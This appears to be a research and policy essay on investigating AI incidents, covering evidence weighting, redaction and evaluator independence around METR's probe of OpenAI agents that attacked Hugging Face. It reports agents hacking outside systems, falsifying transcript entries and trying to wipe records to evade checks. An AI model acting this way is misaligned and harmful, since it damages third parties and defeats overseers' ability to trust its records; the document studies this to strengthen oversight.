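A rate depends on the definition as well as the records, so it means little without its definition. One search found that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates came to about 50%. Both figures may be right, because the earlier estimates used looser criteria, which included some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

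Rates can also mislead when runs affect one another. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine (21%) of the AI Security Institute's 43 runs. Some later agents had reused accounts that an earlier agent left behind, so 21% is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this in a fresh run.

Showing that nothing worse occurred is much harder, partly because a successful cover-up removes its own evidence. Some agents tried to trigger a container reset, which would have wiped recent entries from their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues saw no attempt succeed but acknowledge that they might have missed one that did. They also argue more generally that if agents had progressed to completely concealed tampering, there would probably have been intermediate cases, whereas the falsifications they found were only small tests. This is a good argument for agents that shared each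 step on a message board, but it would be weaker for an agent working alone, which might leave no record of the intermediate steps.

Findings about reasoning can be stated most strongly when they stay close to what the agents wrote. In the sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its height, an analysis agent tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, so most evidently had both in mind. The claim that about 60 of them cared *mainly* about the scorer is weaker, because it depends on which interest mattered more, and many agents never wrote that down.

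The investigators were rightly cautious about attributing the agents' behavior to training. They noticed that agents readily falsified tool results but did not disguise their chains of thought, which a scorer could also have read. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the agents may have learned that scorers ignore them. They may also have picked this up from the ExploitGym paper. The investigators say they aren't sure, and nobody could be sure without a training experiment.

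Predicting how agents will behave in other settings is risky, even for the same agents in the same week. One agent found email credentials and asked the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first one complied. Wijk and colleagues think the agent that objected probably took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who knew only about the hacking would probably have expected both agents to send the email.

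### Counting the same evidence twice

Findings about motive usually rest on several pieces of evidence, none of them decisive. How much confidence the pieces justify together depends on whether they are independent. The opening example, in which a billing agent edited a timing script despite an instruction to leave it alone, illustrates this. The numbers that follow are invented.

Before reading the transcript, the investigators think there is a 10% chance that the edit came from misalignment and a 90% chance that it was a mistake, or odds of 1 to 9. They then find the remark "no need to mention the script" in the chain of thought. Suppose agents write something like this in 60% of cases of misalignment and 10% of mistakes. The remark is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 times as likely if the agent was misaligned, so the investigators multiply the odds by 6. The odds become 6 to 9, which is a 40% chance of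 misalignment.

Next, the investigators rerun the agent with a plain reminder about the script, and it edits the script again. Suppose this also happens in 60% of cases of misalignment and 10% of mistakes, whether or not the agent made the remark. The investigators can then multiply the odds by 6 again, which gives 36 to 9, or an 80% probability of misalignment.

Now suppose the investigators skip the rerun and ask an analysis agent to read the transcript, and it concludes that the agent under investigation knew what it was doing. The analysis agent reaches that verdict in 60% of cases of misalignment and 10% of mistakes, so on its own the verdict would multiply the odds of misalignment by 6, as much as the rerun would. But the analysis agent relies heavily on remarks like the one the investigators have already counted. Among transcripts that contain such a remark, it reaches the same verdict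 in 90% of cases of misalignment and 60% of mistakes, so once the remark has been counted, the verdict multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

| Evidence | Odds of misalignment | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1/9 | 10% |
| The remark | 1/9 × 6 | 40% |
| The remark and the rerun | 1/9 × 6 × 6 | 80% |
| The remark and the verdict, allowing for the overlap | 1/9 × 6 × 1.5 | 50% |
| The remark and the verdict, treated as independent | 1/9 × 6 × 6 | 80% (wrong) |

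Investigators who ignore the overlap will report 80% when their evidence supports 50%. If they also give full weight to the verdict of a second analysis agent with the same habits, they will report 96%.

The result also depends on the prior. With the overlap handled correctly, a prior of 3% rises to about 22%, and a prior of 30% rises to about 79%. Nobody knows what share of AI incidents are misalignment, and we can't estimate it from METR's catalogue of 44 cases because METR picked the most interesting ones. Investigators should therefore say how strongly each piece of evidence favours one explanation over the other, so that readers can calculate the probability from their own priors.

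Some of the evidence in the Hugging Face report overlaps in this way. Wijk and colleagues searched for deception three times and found only rare, weak signs that agents wanted to evade detection by humans. They add that this matches the impression of OpenAI's researchers, and that OpenAI's own monitoring for severe deception, still under way, had found nothing notable. Together, these five checks are somewhat stronger evidence than one search, but much weaker than five independent ones, because the same model carried out all three searches, the last two with similar prompts, and OpenAI was studying the same incident through its own transcripts. If the agents' reasoning didn't mention a motive, all five checks could miss it.

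### Standards from other fields

Digital forensics examiners keep a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. An examiner who seizes a laptop typically copies the disk, computes a hash of the copy and works only on the copy. If the record has no gaps, a court can trust that the files are the ones on the seized laptop.

AI investigators could keep a custody record from the moment a developer exports its transcripts, but, like hashing, this would not expose results that agents had already falsified. The developer is also both the custodian and the company under investigation, and outsiders may never hold the evidence. Wijk and colleagues could read the transcripts only on OpenAI's premises. They later quoted a message whose two halves had become separated in their analysis, and could not check that the halves belonged together.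 A custody record for excerpts would have prevented this. It needs only the transcript's identifier, the passage's position and the name of the person or analysis agent that copied it.

US intelligence agencies have a standard for expressing uncertainty, known as ICD 203 and set out in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.) It ties words to probabilities:

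| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

ODNI distinguishes the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence in the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. An analyst with one weak source might think an attack likely but have little confidence in that estimate. To keep the two apart, the standard forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. However, it does not define the difference between high and moderate confidence. According to the US National Intelligence University (NIU), the 2007 version did not define confidence levels either, and agencies used them inconsistently.

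Separating likelihood from confidence suits AI evidence well, because investigators can often measure a likelihood by rerunning the model. Anthropic's internal research model backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns, which is "very unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale. Confidence in that figure depends on the number of reruns and how closely they resembled the incident.

The scale itself fits less well. It stops at 1%, but investigators may care about behaviour that appears in 1 run in 10,000, since a developer can run a model millions of times. "Likely" is also ambiguous. "The model is likely to attack outsiders" could mean that it does so in most runs, or that the investigators think it would probably do so every time. A report should give the frequency as a number and use probability words only for how confident the investigators are. A percentage is still no use for a question that has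 no single answer, such as whether Mythos 5 "knew" that its victims were real.

Air crash investigations offer a standard for stating causes. The US National Transportation Safety Board normally publishes preliminary facts within about a month and takes a year or two to determine the "probable cause", often with a list of contributing factors. Calling the cause "probable" lets investigators commit to an explanation without claiming certainty. Interested parties can ask the board to reconsider if new evidence appears.

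A probable-cause statement for the Hugging Face attack might be that agents wanted to get past a transcript check that they wrongly expected, and that impossible tasks and a shared package store contributed. The published evidence supports this, but the statement leaves out training, which may matter most for preventing a repeat, and a reader would not notice the omission. Crash investigators can also compare a broken part with a long record of similar failures and test it on a bench, whereas AI investigators have only a short record, and their nearest equivalent to a bench test is retraining the model. In US criminal law, "probable cause" also means the grounds police need to make an arrest.

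A list of causes, each graded separately, would suit AI incidents better. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes a simple version of this, the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which marks each label "known" or "potential". In the Hugging Face case, the impossible tasks would be a known cause, and the rewards for cheating during training would be a potential one.

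### METR's split verdict on Anthropic's risk report

Evaluators can also judge a conclusion separately from the argument for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view in October. METR's best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

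The two halves are consistent. To cause a catastrophe, a model must be capable of one, act in a way that leads to one and get past the safeguards. If it clearly lacks the capability, the risk is low even when nobody knows much about its motives. But how long the verdict will hold depends on the reason for it, which someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss. Confidence based on limited capability weakens with every more capable release, while good alignment or strong monitoring might carry over to the next model.

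In its report, Anthropic claims that unknown severe misalignment running throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", based on four arguments that each establish only that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but two of these may not be. One relies on experience with earlier models and the other on an assessment of the current models' alignment. Anthropic presumably judged its earlier models partly through similar assessments, so a flaw in the method would weaken both arguments. Outsiders also can't easily tell what probability Anthropic means by "very unlikely". On the intelligence scale it means 5% to 20%, which would be alarming here, but Anthropic may well mean something much smaller.

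METR read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Disclosing this is useful even when an evaluator can't describe the examples, because readers then know which way to adjust their own view. Jurkovic and colleagues also state that their review was relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. They assessed Anthropic's argument without independently testing its models.

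Other METR reviews drew different distinctions. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. That criticism is weaker and more defensible than saying the risk was high. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A regulator could act on that finding because it separates present danger from the signal to start preparing.

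Sometimes the evidence does not support a definite verdict. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. More access alone would therefore not have settled the question.

### Qualified reports that people can act on

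All this caution could make reports useless. The August report on the Hugging Face attack runs to 91 pages with 133 footnotes, and many of its most important qualifications are in the footnotes. A busy official could reasonably conclude that the investigators were not sure of anything. Investigators may also be tempted to hedge every sentence equally, because then nobody can prove them wrong. ODNI tells analysts to "not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong" and to put the main message first.

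Qualifications are useful when readers can tell from them which decisions can go ahead. A developer can cut its test machines off from the internet without knowing the model's motive, so doubts about motive shouldn't delay the first report or weaken its wording.

The law already requires some early reporting. Sidhu and colleagues list the deadlines in the EU's AI Act: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines apply to companies, not outside evaluators, and many incidents fall outside the legal definitions. But with deadlines this short, officials will often have to act before anyone can run a careful experiment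 on motive.

Evaluators can meet both needs by publishing in stages. At each stage, they would date their findings, give a confidence level for each one and explain what would change it. The table shows what part of such a report might have looked like on 7 August, after the second visit to OpenAI. The report's wording is invented, but the last column gives what the investigators later found.

| Finding | Confidence on 7 August | What would change it | After the third visit |
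|---|---|---|---|
| Agents used the message board to coordinate the attack | High | Signs that somebody had altered the board | Unchanged |
| "PHASEONE" is a stage in a shared project | Low: most authors of the messages are unknown | Tracing messages that use the word to their authors | Wrong: it is part of an agent's name |
| Nearly all agents on the board joined the attack | Low: OpenAI chose the transcripts for signs of intrusion | Transcripts chosen by use of the board alone | About 700 of 1,200 joined |
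| No agent has falsified its transcript | Low: no search has looked for this specifically | A dedicated search | Wrong: at least 96 transcripts contain falsified results |

A table like this is easier to write with hindsight, but the investigators already had every reason in the second column by 7 August. OpenAI could have used the third column to decide which data to collect next. A reader who acted only on the high-confidence finding would not have made a mistake.

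The most serious objection to publishing low-confidence findings early is that people remember the first version. Journalists may quote a finding without its confidence label, and a correction three weeks later gets less attention. Investigators can limit the damage by leaving guesses about motive out of the summary until they have tested them. Anthropic's July suggestion that its incidents were closer to operational failures would have been a good one to leave out.

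They should also keep the old versions available. After revising its May review, METR published the original and the updated version together, each with an appendix describing the differences. Readers could then see whether new evidence had changed METR's conclusions or only how it worded them. ODNI asks for something similar when analysts change a major judgement.

Extra stages also take time, because the developer may want to review each one for confidential material. A first stage of one or two pages, limited to events and gaps in the records, would give the developer much less to review. Later stages can be longer. Any verdict that depends on a model's limited capabilities should name the models it covers and lapse when the developer starts using a stronger one.

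## Access, redaction and independence

OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the August report on the Hugging Face attack before METR published it. Readers therefore have to look at the terms of the investigation as well as the evidence to decide how far to trust the findings.

### What OpenAI and the investigators agreed

Two of the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy. The policy allows free use of a developer's models, so the investigators accepted the roughly $400,000 worth of model use that their analysis needed.

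The evaluators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data, and OpenAI decided what to supply. Developers have some security reason to keep such data on their own systems. According to METR's *Updates*, METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's infrastructure, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

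OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work. It could redact any other non-public information, which included most of the report because nearly all of the agents' messages and reasoning were non-public. OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

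The public version could include only thirty verbatim excerpts from chains of thought, while the private version that the investigators gave OpenAI contained more than 100. They paraphrased some of the others in the public version, putting curly brackets around each paraphrase and angle brackets around any part they weren't sure they had understood.

That is careful work, but a paraphrase can lose the words that a finding about motive depends on. For example, one agent looked for a "less suspicious" way to load its code. If the investigators had written only that it wanted to avoid attention, readers would not have known to ask whose suspicion the agent meant.

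### How to read the redaction statement

According to a one-sentence redaction summary on the report's first page, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions", except where noted in the text. When OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on how to describe the gap, so what readers can learn about a redaction depends on the outcome of those discussions.

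| What OpenAI removed | What a reader can see |
|---|---|
| Important information that the two sides agreed how to describe | A note in the text |
| Important information that they could not agree how to describe | A warning in the statement on the first page |
| Information that the investigators considered unimportant to their conclusions | Possibly nothing |

The August statement contains no warning, so the text should mention every important gap. Readers can check which finding each note affects. OpenAI removed part of the name PHASEONE[big], which affects no finding. It removed the exact lengths of the transcripts, which matters only for estimates of how much the investigators had to read. It also removed the reasons for correcting one estimate of missing activity, so readers have to take a few percentage points of completeness on trust.

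The most serious note concerns HPIM. OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the model. Readers can still trust the sequence of events as far as the evidence supports it, but the description of HPIM is incomplete. The redacted context includes some of the most useful information for judging whether other models might behave the same way.

The investigators decide what counts as important, and a different reader might disagree. METR called this a subjective judgement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies had removed "interesting pieces of color" that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not qualify its summary statement or mark the gaps in the text. A redaction that is unimportant to the seven questions in the agreement can also be very important to a question the agreement doesn't cover.

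The statement applies only to information that the investigators had. OpenAI would not have needed to redact a transcript it never gave them, so the statement can't be used to tell whether any transcripts were missing. To find such gaps, readers have to check the investigators' account of their data.

### Redactions that readers know about

METR's autumn reviews of Anthropic show why the rules matter more than the number of redactions. For the October review of Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic could redact any passage or veto publication, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change any conclusion during the publication review.

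Under the terms for November, Anthropic could still redact any non-public information, but METR could now disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. In its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions.

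Anthropic had more power over the October review than the November one, although the October review looks freer because nothing is missing from it. A developer with a veto can suppress an unwelcome review, so readers see only the reviews it was willing to allow. Readers of the November report saw much less of the evidence, but they knew that some was missing. The November terms are better for that reason, even though outsiders can barely check the resulting report.

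Outsiders who can't check the evidence must trust METR's judgement. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the field cannot develop safety standards that way. Writing in a personal capacity a month after the Hugging Face report, Cotra worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every invoice because other accountants would apply much the same rules, but two AI evaluators might read the same confidential evidence and disagree, and nobody outside could tell which was right.

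### The effect of wanting to be invited back

A developer can influence a report without redacting anything. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They write that they knew "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and that these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". They still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

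Protecting future access serves the public as well as the investigators. If a harsh report persuades other developers to keep outsiders away, the public will learn less about the next incident. But readers of the August report cannot tell how much they lost for the sake of that access, because the investigators do not say which decisions were affected.

The effect is probably greatest on emphasis and tone. The investigators thank OpenAI several times, praise its openness and call the exercise an excellent precedent. Much of this praise may be deserved, but it is easy to give and helps to preserve access, so readers have more reason to discount it than the findings. The investigators are less likely to have softened the facts much, since the report describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents knowingly attacking another company.

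METR had similarly admitted in its Frontier Risk Report that its relationships with companies influenced the design of the whole process. It offered participants a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without METR announcing it. Readers of a report produced on those terms can't assume that it includes every company METR examined.

Evaluators could make such pressure easier to judge. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality, could compare the draft written before the developer's review with the published version and say whether any conclusion had become weaker. More simply, investigators could state whether their conclusions changed during the review, as METR did in October. In August such a statement would have needed explanation, because the conclusions also changed as new data arrived.

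### The case against the August investigation

Jackson and Ford (2026) made the critics' case in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, the day after the report was published. They credited OpenAI for bringing in outsiders and called the investigators some of the most respected people in their field. But there were only three investigators, and they had six days to examine more than a thousand long transcripts. They had to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack, and Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". OpenAI had also narrowed the scope, limited the dates and withheld the main model.

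Jackson and Ford's central objection is that OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they saw, although it had a great deal to lose. OpenAI would also decide what to do about the findings. Jackson and Ford accept that there could have been legitimate reasons for some of the limits OpenAI set, given the size of the task.

The investigators reply that OpenAI improved the terms as the work went on. It invited them back twice, raised the limits on their use of its model and eventually supplied a dataset they could test for completeness. Wijk and colleagues believe the broader data greatly strengthened the report. They also see value in bringing in outsiders early, while the developer is still working out what happened, and hope others will follow the example.

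This reply answers the complaint about data fairly well. A company trying to hide the scale of the attack would be unlikely to repeat the investigators' tracing test, confirm that most of the evidence was missing and then supply it. The reply doesn't answer the complaint about scope, because the seven questions stayed the same through all three visits. More people could also have read the sweeps that the team had no time to absorb, and OpenAI's generous supply of computing power didn't make up for the lack of readers.

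The extra visits also partly support the critics. Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" during the last visit. The later visits depended on an invitation, and if OpenAI had been too busy to extend one, the investigators would have had to publish a much less accurate account or nothing.

METR's August report evidently did not end its relationship with OpenAI. In October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. In November OpenAI made METR one of its four embedded assessors. This is some reassuring evidence that an evaluator can criticize a company and keep its access, but it can't show what would have happened after a harsher report, and METR had deliberately taken the relationship into account when it wrote this one.

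The value of the precedent depends on whether other developers copy the second and third visits or cite a two-day visit, a fixed list of questions and thirty quotations as accepted practice. Cotra wrote on X that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily, and she did not defend the arrangement as a model for the future.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents

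Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement with METR to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. METR has considerably wider access than OpenAI gave. Anthropic says METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which would let it look for a broader pattern. Employees may share confidential information with METR. The two sides can extend the initial eight-week period by agreement, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

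Anthropic did not mention publication rights when it described the agreement. The omission matters because METR's other work for Anthropic that autumn ranged from a review that Anthropic could veto to one where METR could disclose every important redaction. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. If those terms also apply to the incident investigation, METR will have more control over its text than it had at OpenAI.

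METR does not appear to have published any findings on these incidents by early December. Its list of updates runs to 5 November and includes no such report, but the list is weak evidence by itself because it also leaves out the August report on Hugging Face. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended by 25 November unless the two sides extended them. Anthropic's own account of the incidents is therefore still the best available.

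Anthropic's investigation was slower than OpenAI's from the negotiations onward. OpenAI reached terms with its investigators eight days after disclosing its part in the attack. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July and was still "planning to work with METR" on 31 August. Neither company has explained what took up the time, but the two cases suggest a trade-off between speed and scope. OpenAI's narrow terms led to a public report 36 days after its disclosure. Anthropic's broader terms may lead to better answers about causes, but four months after its disclosure, METR had given outsiders none.

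Anthropic made outsiders less dependent on METR by publishing the transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package. It did so to let others build on its analysis, and anybody can now read the run and dispute Anthropic's interpretation. OpenAI could not easily have published 1,300 transcripts full of stolen credentials and working attacks, but it could have released a few complete ones after removing the dangerous details. Those would have given readers context that thirty short excerpts cannot.

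### The dismissals at OpenAI

Permission for staff to speak to evaluators proved very important. On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the three denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

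OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the information was or which policies it meant.

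Korbak said he was told that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but said that talking to METR was his job. He received no further details, so it isn't clear whether the communications had anything to do with the Hugging Face investigation. The letter says that Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and that he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

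Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share or how to share it. The rules may also have been unclear, or OpenAI may have applied them more strictly to people who had become inconvenient. OpenAI could strengthen its case by naming the policy, which it could do without revealing the information.

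An employee who sees a colleague dismissed over contact with METR, and doesn't know exactly what the colleague did wrong, has good reason to say less, whoever is right about the dismissal. The three dismissed employees wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" as they had before, though this is their impression and they have an interest in the dispute.

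In the Hugging Face investigation, caution like that could have removed some important leads. The researchers' remarks about training for collaboration and about earlier message boards both went beyond the agreed scope, and a researcher who answered only what the agreement required might not have mentioned either subject.

Anonymity gives limited protection. Wijk and colleagues attribute the remark about collaboration to "one researcher", but they spoke to only nine in any depth, and OpenAI read the drafts. Managers could probably have guessed who said it.

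Anthropic's agreement partly addresses the problem by allowing employees to share confidential information with METR. Written permission works best if staff can see it before an interview and if it specifies which subjects and channels it covers. It should also protect employees who share something in good faith through the approved channel, even if they misjudged what the permission covered. Evaluators should find out what protection their sources have before asking them to speak freely.

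### Money, access and control of the text

People who call an investigation "independent" may mean that the investigators don't depend on the developer for money, that they can obtain evidence without the developer's consent, or that they control what they publish. An evaluator can have any one of these kinds of independence without the others.

METR is fairly independent financially. It is funded by donations and says it discloses in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August, partly to investigate incidents. The $400,000 of free model use at OpenAI is less than 0.6% of that, so METR could have paid for it.

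METR could not have bought everything that came with the free credits, because only OpenAI could raise the limit on how fast the investigators used its model or switch off the filters that blocked their work. Anthropic has said that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial part of that test, but the operational part is much harder for any evaluator to meet while developers control the models and the records.

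METR's standard policy against payment applies to its assessments generally, so the table compares only access and control of the text.

| Investigation or review | Access | Control of the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, August | Data on request, interviews, no use of HPIM, scope limited to seven questions | OpenAI could redact non-public information; investigators could describe their terms |
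| Anthropic's four incidents, agreed in September | Transcripts from a wider period, staff free to share confidential information | Absent from Anthropic's summary of the agreement |
| Anthropic's misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| AI research at Anthropic, November | Internal risk report and extensive other non-public data | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had, and whether it mattered |

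None of these gave METR a right to evidence that the developer did not want to share, and none of their published terms give METR the final say over its text. Air crash investigators do not need an airline's invitation, and the airline can't edit their report. By that standard the August investigation was not independent, although the investigators were free to reach their own conclusions and there is no sign that OpenAI dictated any. A more accurate name would be "outside investigation with the developer's consent".

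Evaluators and researchers have begun to publish standards for this kind of work, mostly for routine assessments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least once a quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. A quarterly report would be far too slow for the first account of an incident, but an escalation procedure could be very useful on the day an incident is discovered.

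Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' safety claims. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings. The approach suits cases where a developer has already made a claim, such as that its monitors would catch a certain kind of attack. It is less suited to investigating an incident, because the developer may not know enough in the first days to claim anything.

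METR's post of 28 July is the closest thing to a standard for investigating incidents. It covers the questions to ask, the access to request and how investigators should share the results. But it is a proposal, and a developer that prefers a narrower investigation, or none, can ignore it. A day later, METR agreed to terms at OpenAI that fell well short of what it had proposed.

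## Being ready before the next incident

METR and OpenAI negotiated their terms during an emergency. OpenAI had to find transcripts, desks and computing power for outsiders while its own staff were still tracing the attack. The two sides could have settled most of this before the incident. GovAI lists faster work on incidents among the five main benefits of giving evaluators early access, because the contracts would already exist and the evaluators would know the systems.

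### What to settle in advance

The last column of the table contains estimates based on the published dates of the 2026 investigations. They assume that everything else would have gone as it did.

| Preparation | Delay it would remove | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| A signed contract that takes effect when an incident occurs | Eight days between OpenAI's disclosure and its agreement with METR; over a month at Anthropic | 5 to 8 days at OpenAI, about a month at Anthropic |
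| Security clearance for named investigators | None on record at OpenAI, where work began on the evening of the agreement | None at OpenAI; perhaps a week for people new to a developer |
| A data-request template | Twelve days between the request for broader data and its arrival | 7 to 10 days |
| Analysis software, installed and tested | Tool-building on the first two visits | 1 to 2 days on site |
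| A high computing limit | A limit on the first visit that was a tenth of the final one | About one working day on site |
| Exemption from filters on hacking content | Blocked analysis at the start | A few hours to a day on site |
| Rules and deadlines for redaction | OpenAI's reviews of drafts, which filled much of ten days | 2 to 4 days |

Having the contract, data template and redaction rules ready in advance might have saved a total of 14 to 22 days at OpenAI. The August report appeared 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure, so with that preparation it might have appeared in two to three weeks. The investigators ran out of time on every visit, so they would probably have used any time saved on site to improve the analysis rather than to publish earlier.

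A contract needs a trigger that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how serious an event is. For example, it could take effect whenever an agent uses credentials for a system outside its task. GovAI points out that many triggers are visible only inside the developer, so evaluators still depend on the developer to notify them. The contract should also let investigators ask for evidence that nobody anticipated needing. GovAI recommends that developers grant such requests unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and share that reason with the evaluator.

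Lawyers will spend the longest on the contract terms that deal with lawsuits. According to GovAI, a US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a data breach report that a security consultant had prepared for it. AI companies face this risk too. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that an advocacy group sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law. A developer facing a lawsuit may hesitate to let outsiders write down what they find. The contract can require evaluators to warn the developer of any legal demand for their notes and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. It can also promise that the developer won't sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope.

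Clearing people in advance would have saved little time at OpenAI, but METR could have sent a larger team if OpenAI had already vetted ten people and set aside laptops for them. The three investigators could not read everything their sweeps produced.

The Decoder's account of the access METR wants is a good starting point for a data-request template. The events of August suggest adding some detail:

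- every run in a stated period that touched a named shared system, whether or not the agent did anything wrong;
- the exact search rule the developer used, with a count of the runs it left out and a random sample of them;
- the time of each action;
- copies of shared systems from before any repair;
- a supervised way to question each model involved, or a written reason for refusing.

A template written in June could have included a blank for the message board's address, which nobody could have known then. On the first evening, that blank would have prompted the investigators to ask for transcripts from every agent that used the board. Instead, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts it had chosen.

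Software is easier to prepare. METR's June progress report (2026) describes Hawk, METR's open-source platform for running evaluations at scale. Investigators would also need tools for searching transcripts, tracing messages and sampling evidence, ready to run on the developer's machines. Before an incident, they could practise on old transcripts with planted cases to estimate how much their searches miss.

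A low computing limit slows an investigation even when there are few transcripts. If the 285 transcripts of early August averaged ten million tokens, eight full sweeps would have taken about 9.5 hours at the first visit's limit and just under an hour at the final one.

Wijk and colleagues call the exemption from OpenAI's hacking filters crucial to their work. OpenAI also gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safety restrictions for some of the analysis. A model like that could help an attacker, so a standing exemption should apply only to named accounts on the developer's own machines, with a log of every use. Investigators who want to check the first model's reading with a second developer's model will need an exemption from that developer too.

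### A plan for the first 72 hours

An early-stage proposal, posted on an online forum to invite criticism, assigns responsibilities for the first three days after an incident. In the first six hours, the developer secures logs, records which model versions were running and restricts access to the evidence. It does not yet try to explain what happened. By the end of the first day, the developer writes a preliminary report that separates observations from inferences and ranks the competing explanations. By then, an independent evaluator also has secure access and can challenge the developer's account.

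Under the proposal, more experts work on the diagnosis on the second day, but public officials decide whether to halt the model or warn other laboratories, on the grounds that technical knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to decide which burdens society should bear. On the third day, the public learns whether the developer has paused access, who is investigating and when to expect the next update. Details that could help someone repeat the attack go only to people who need them.

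The order is sensible, and Anthropic's July account shows the danger of explaining an incident too early. But under the proposal, officials would handle warnings to affected software maintainers, and not until the second day. If an agent has stolen an organisation's passwords, the developer should tell that organisation within hours, even if the developer can't yet explain the theft.

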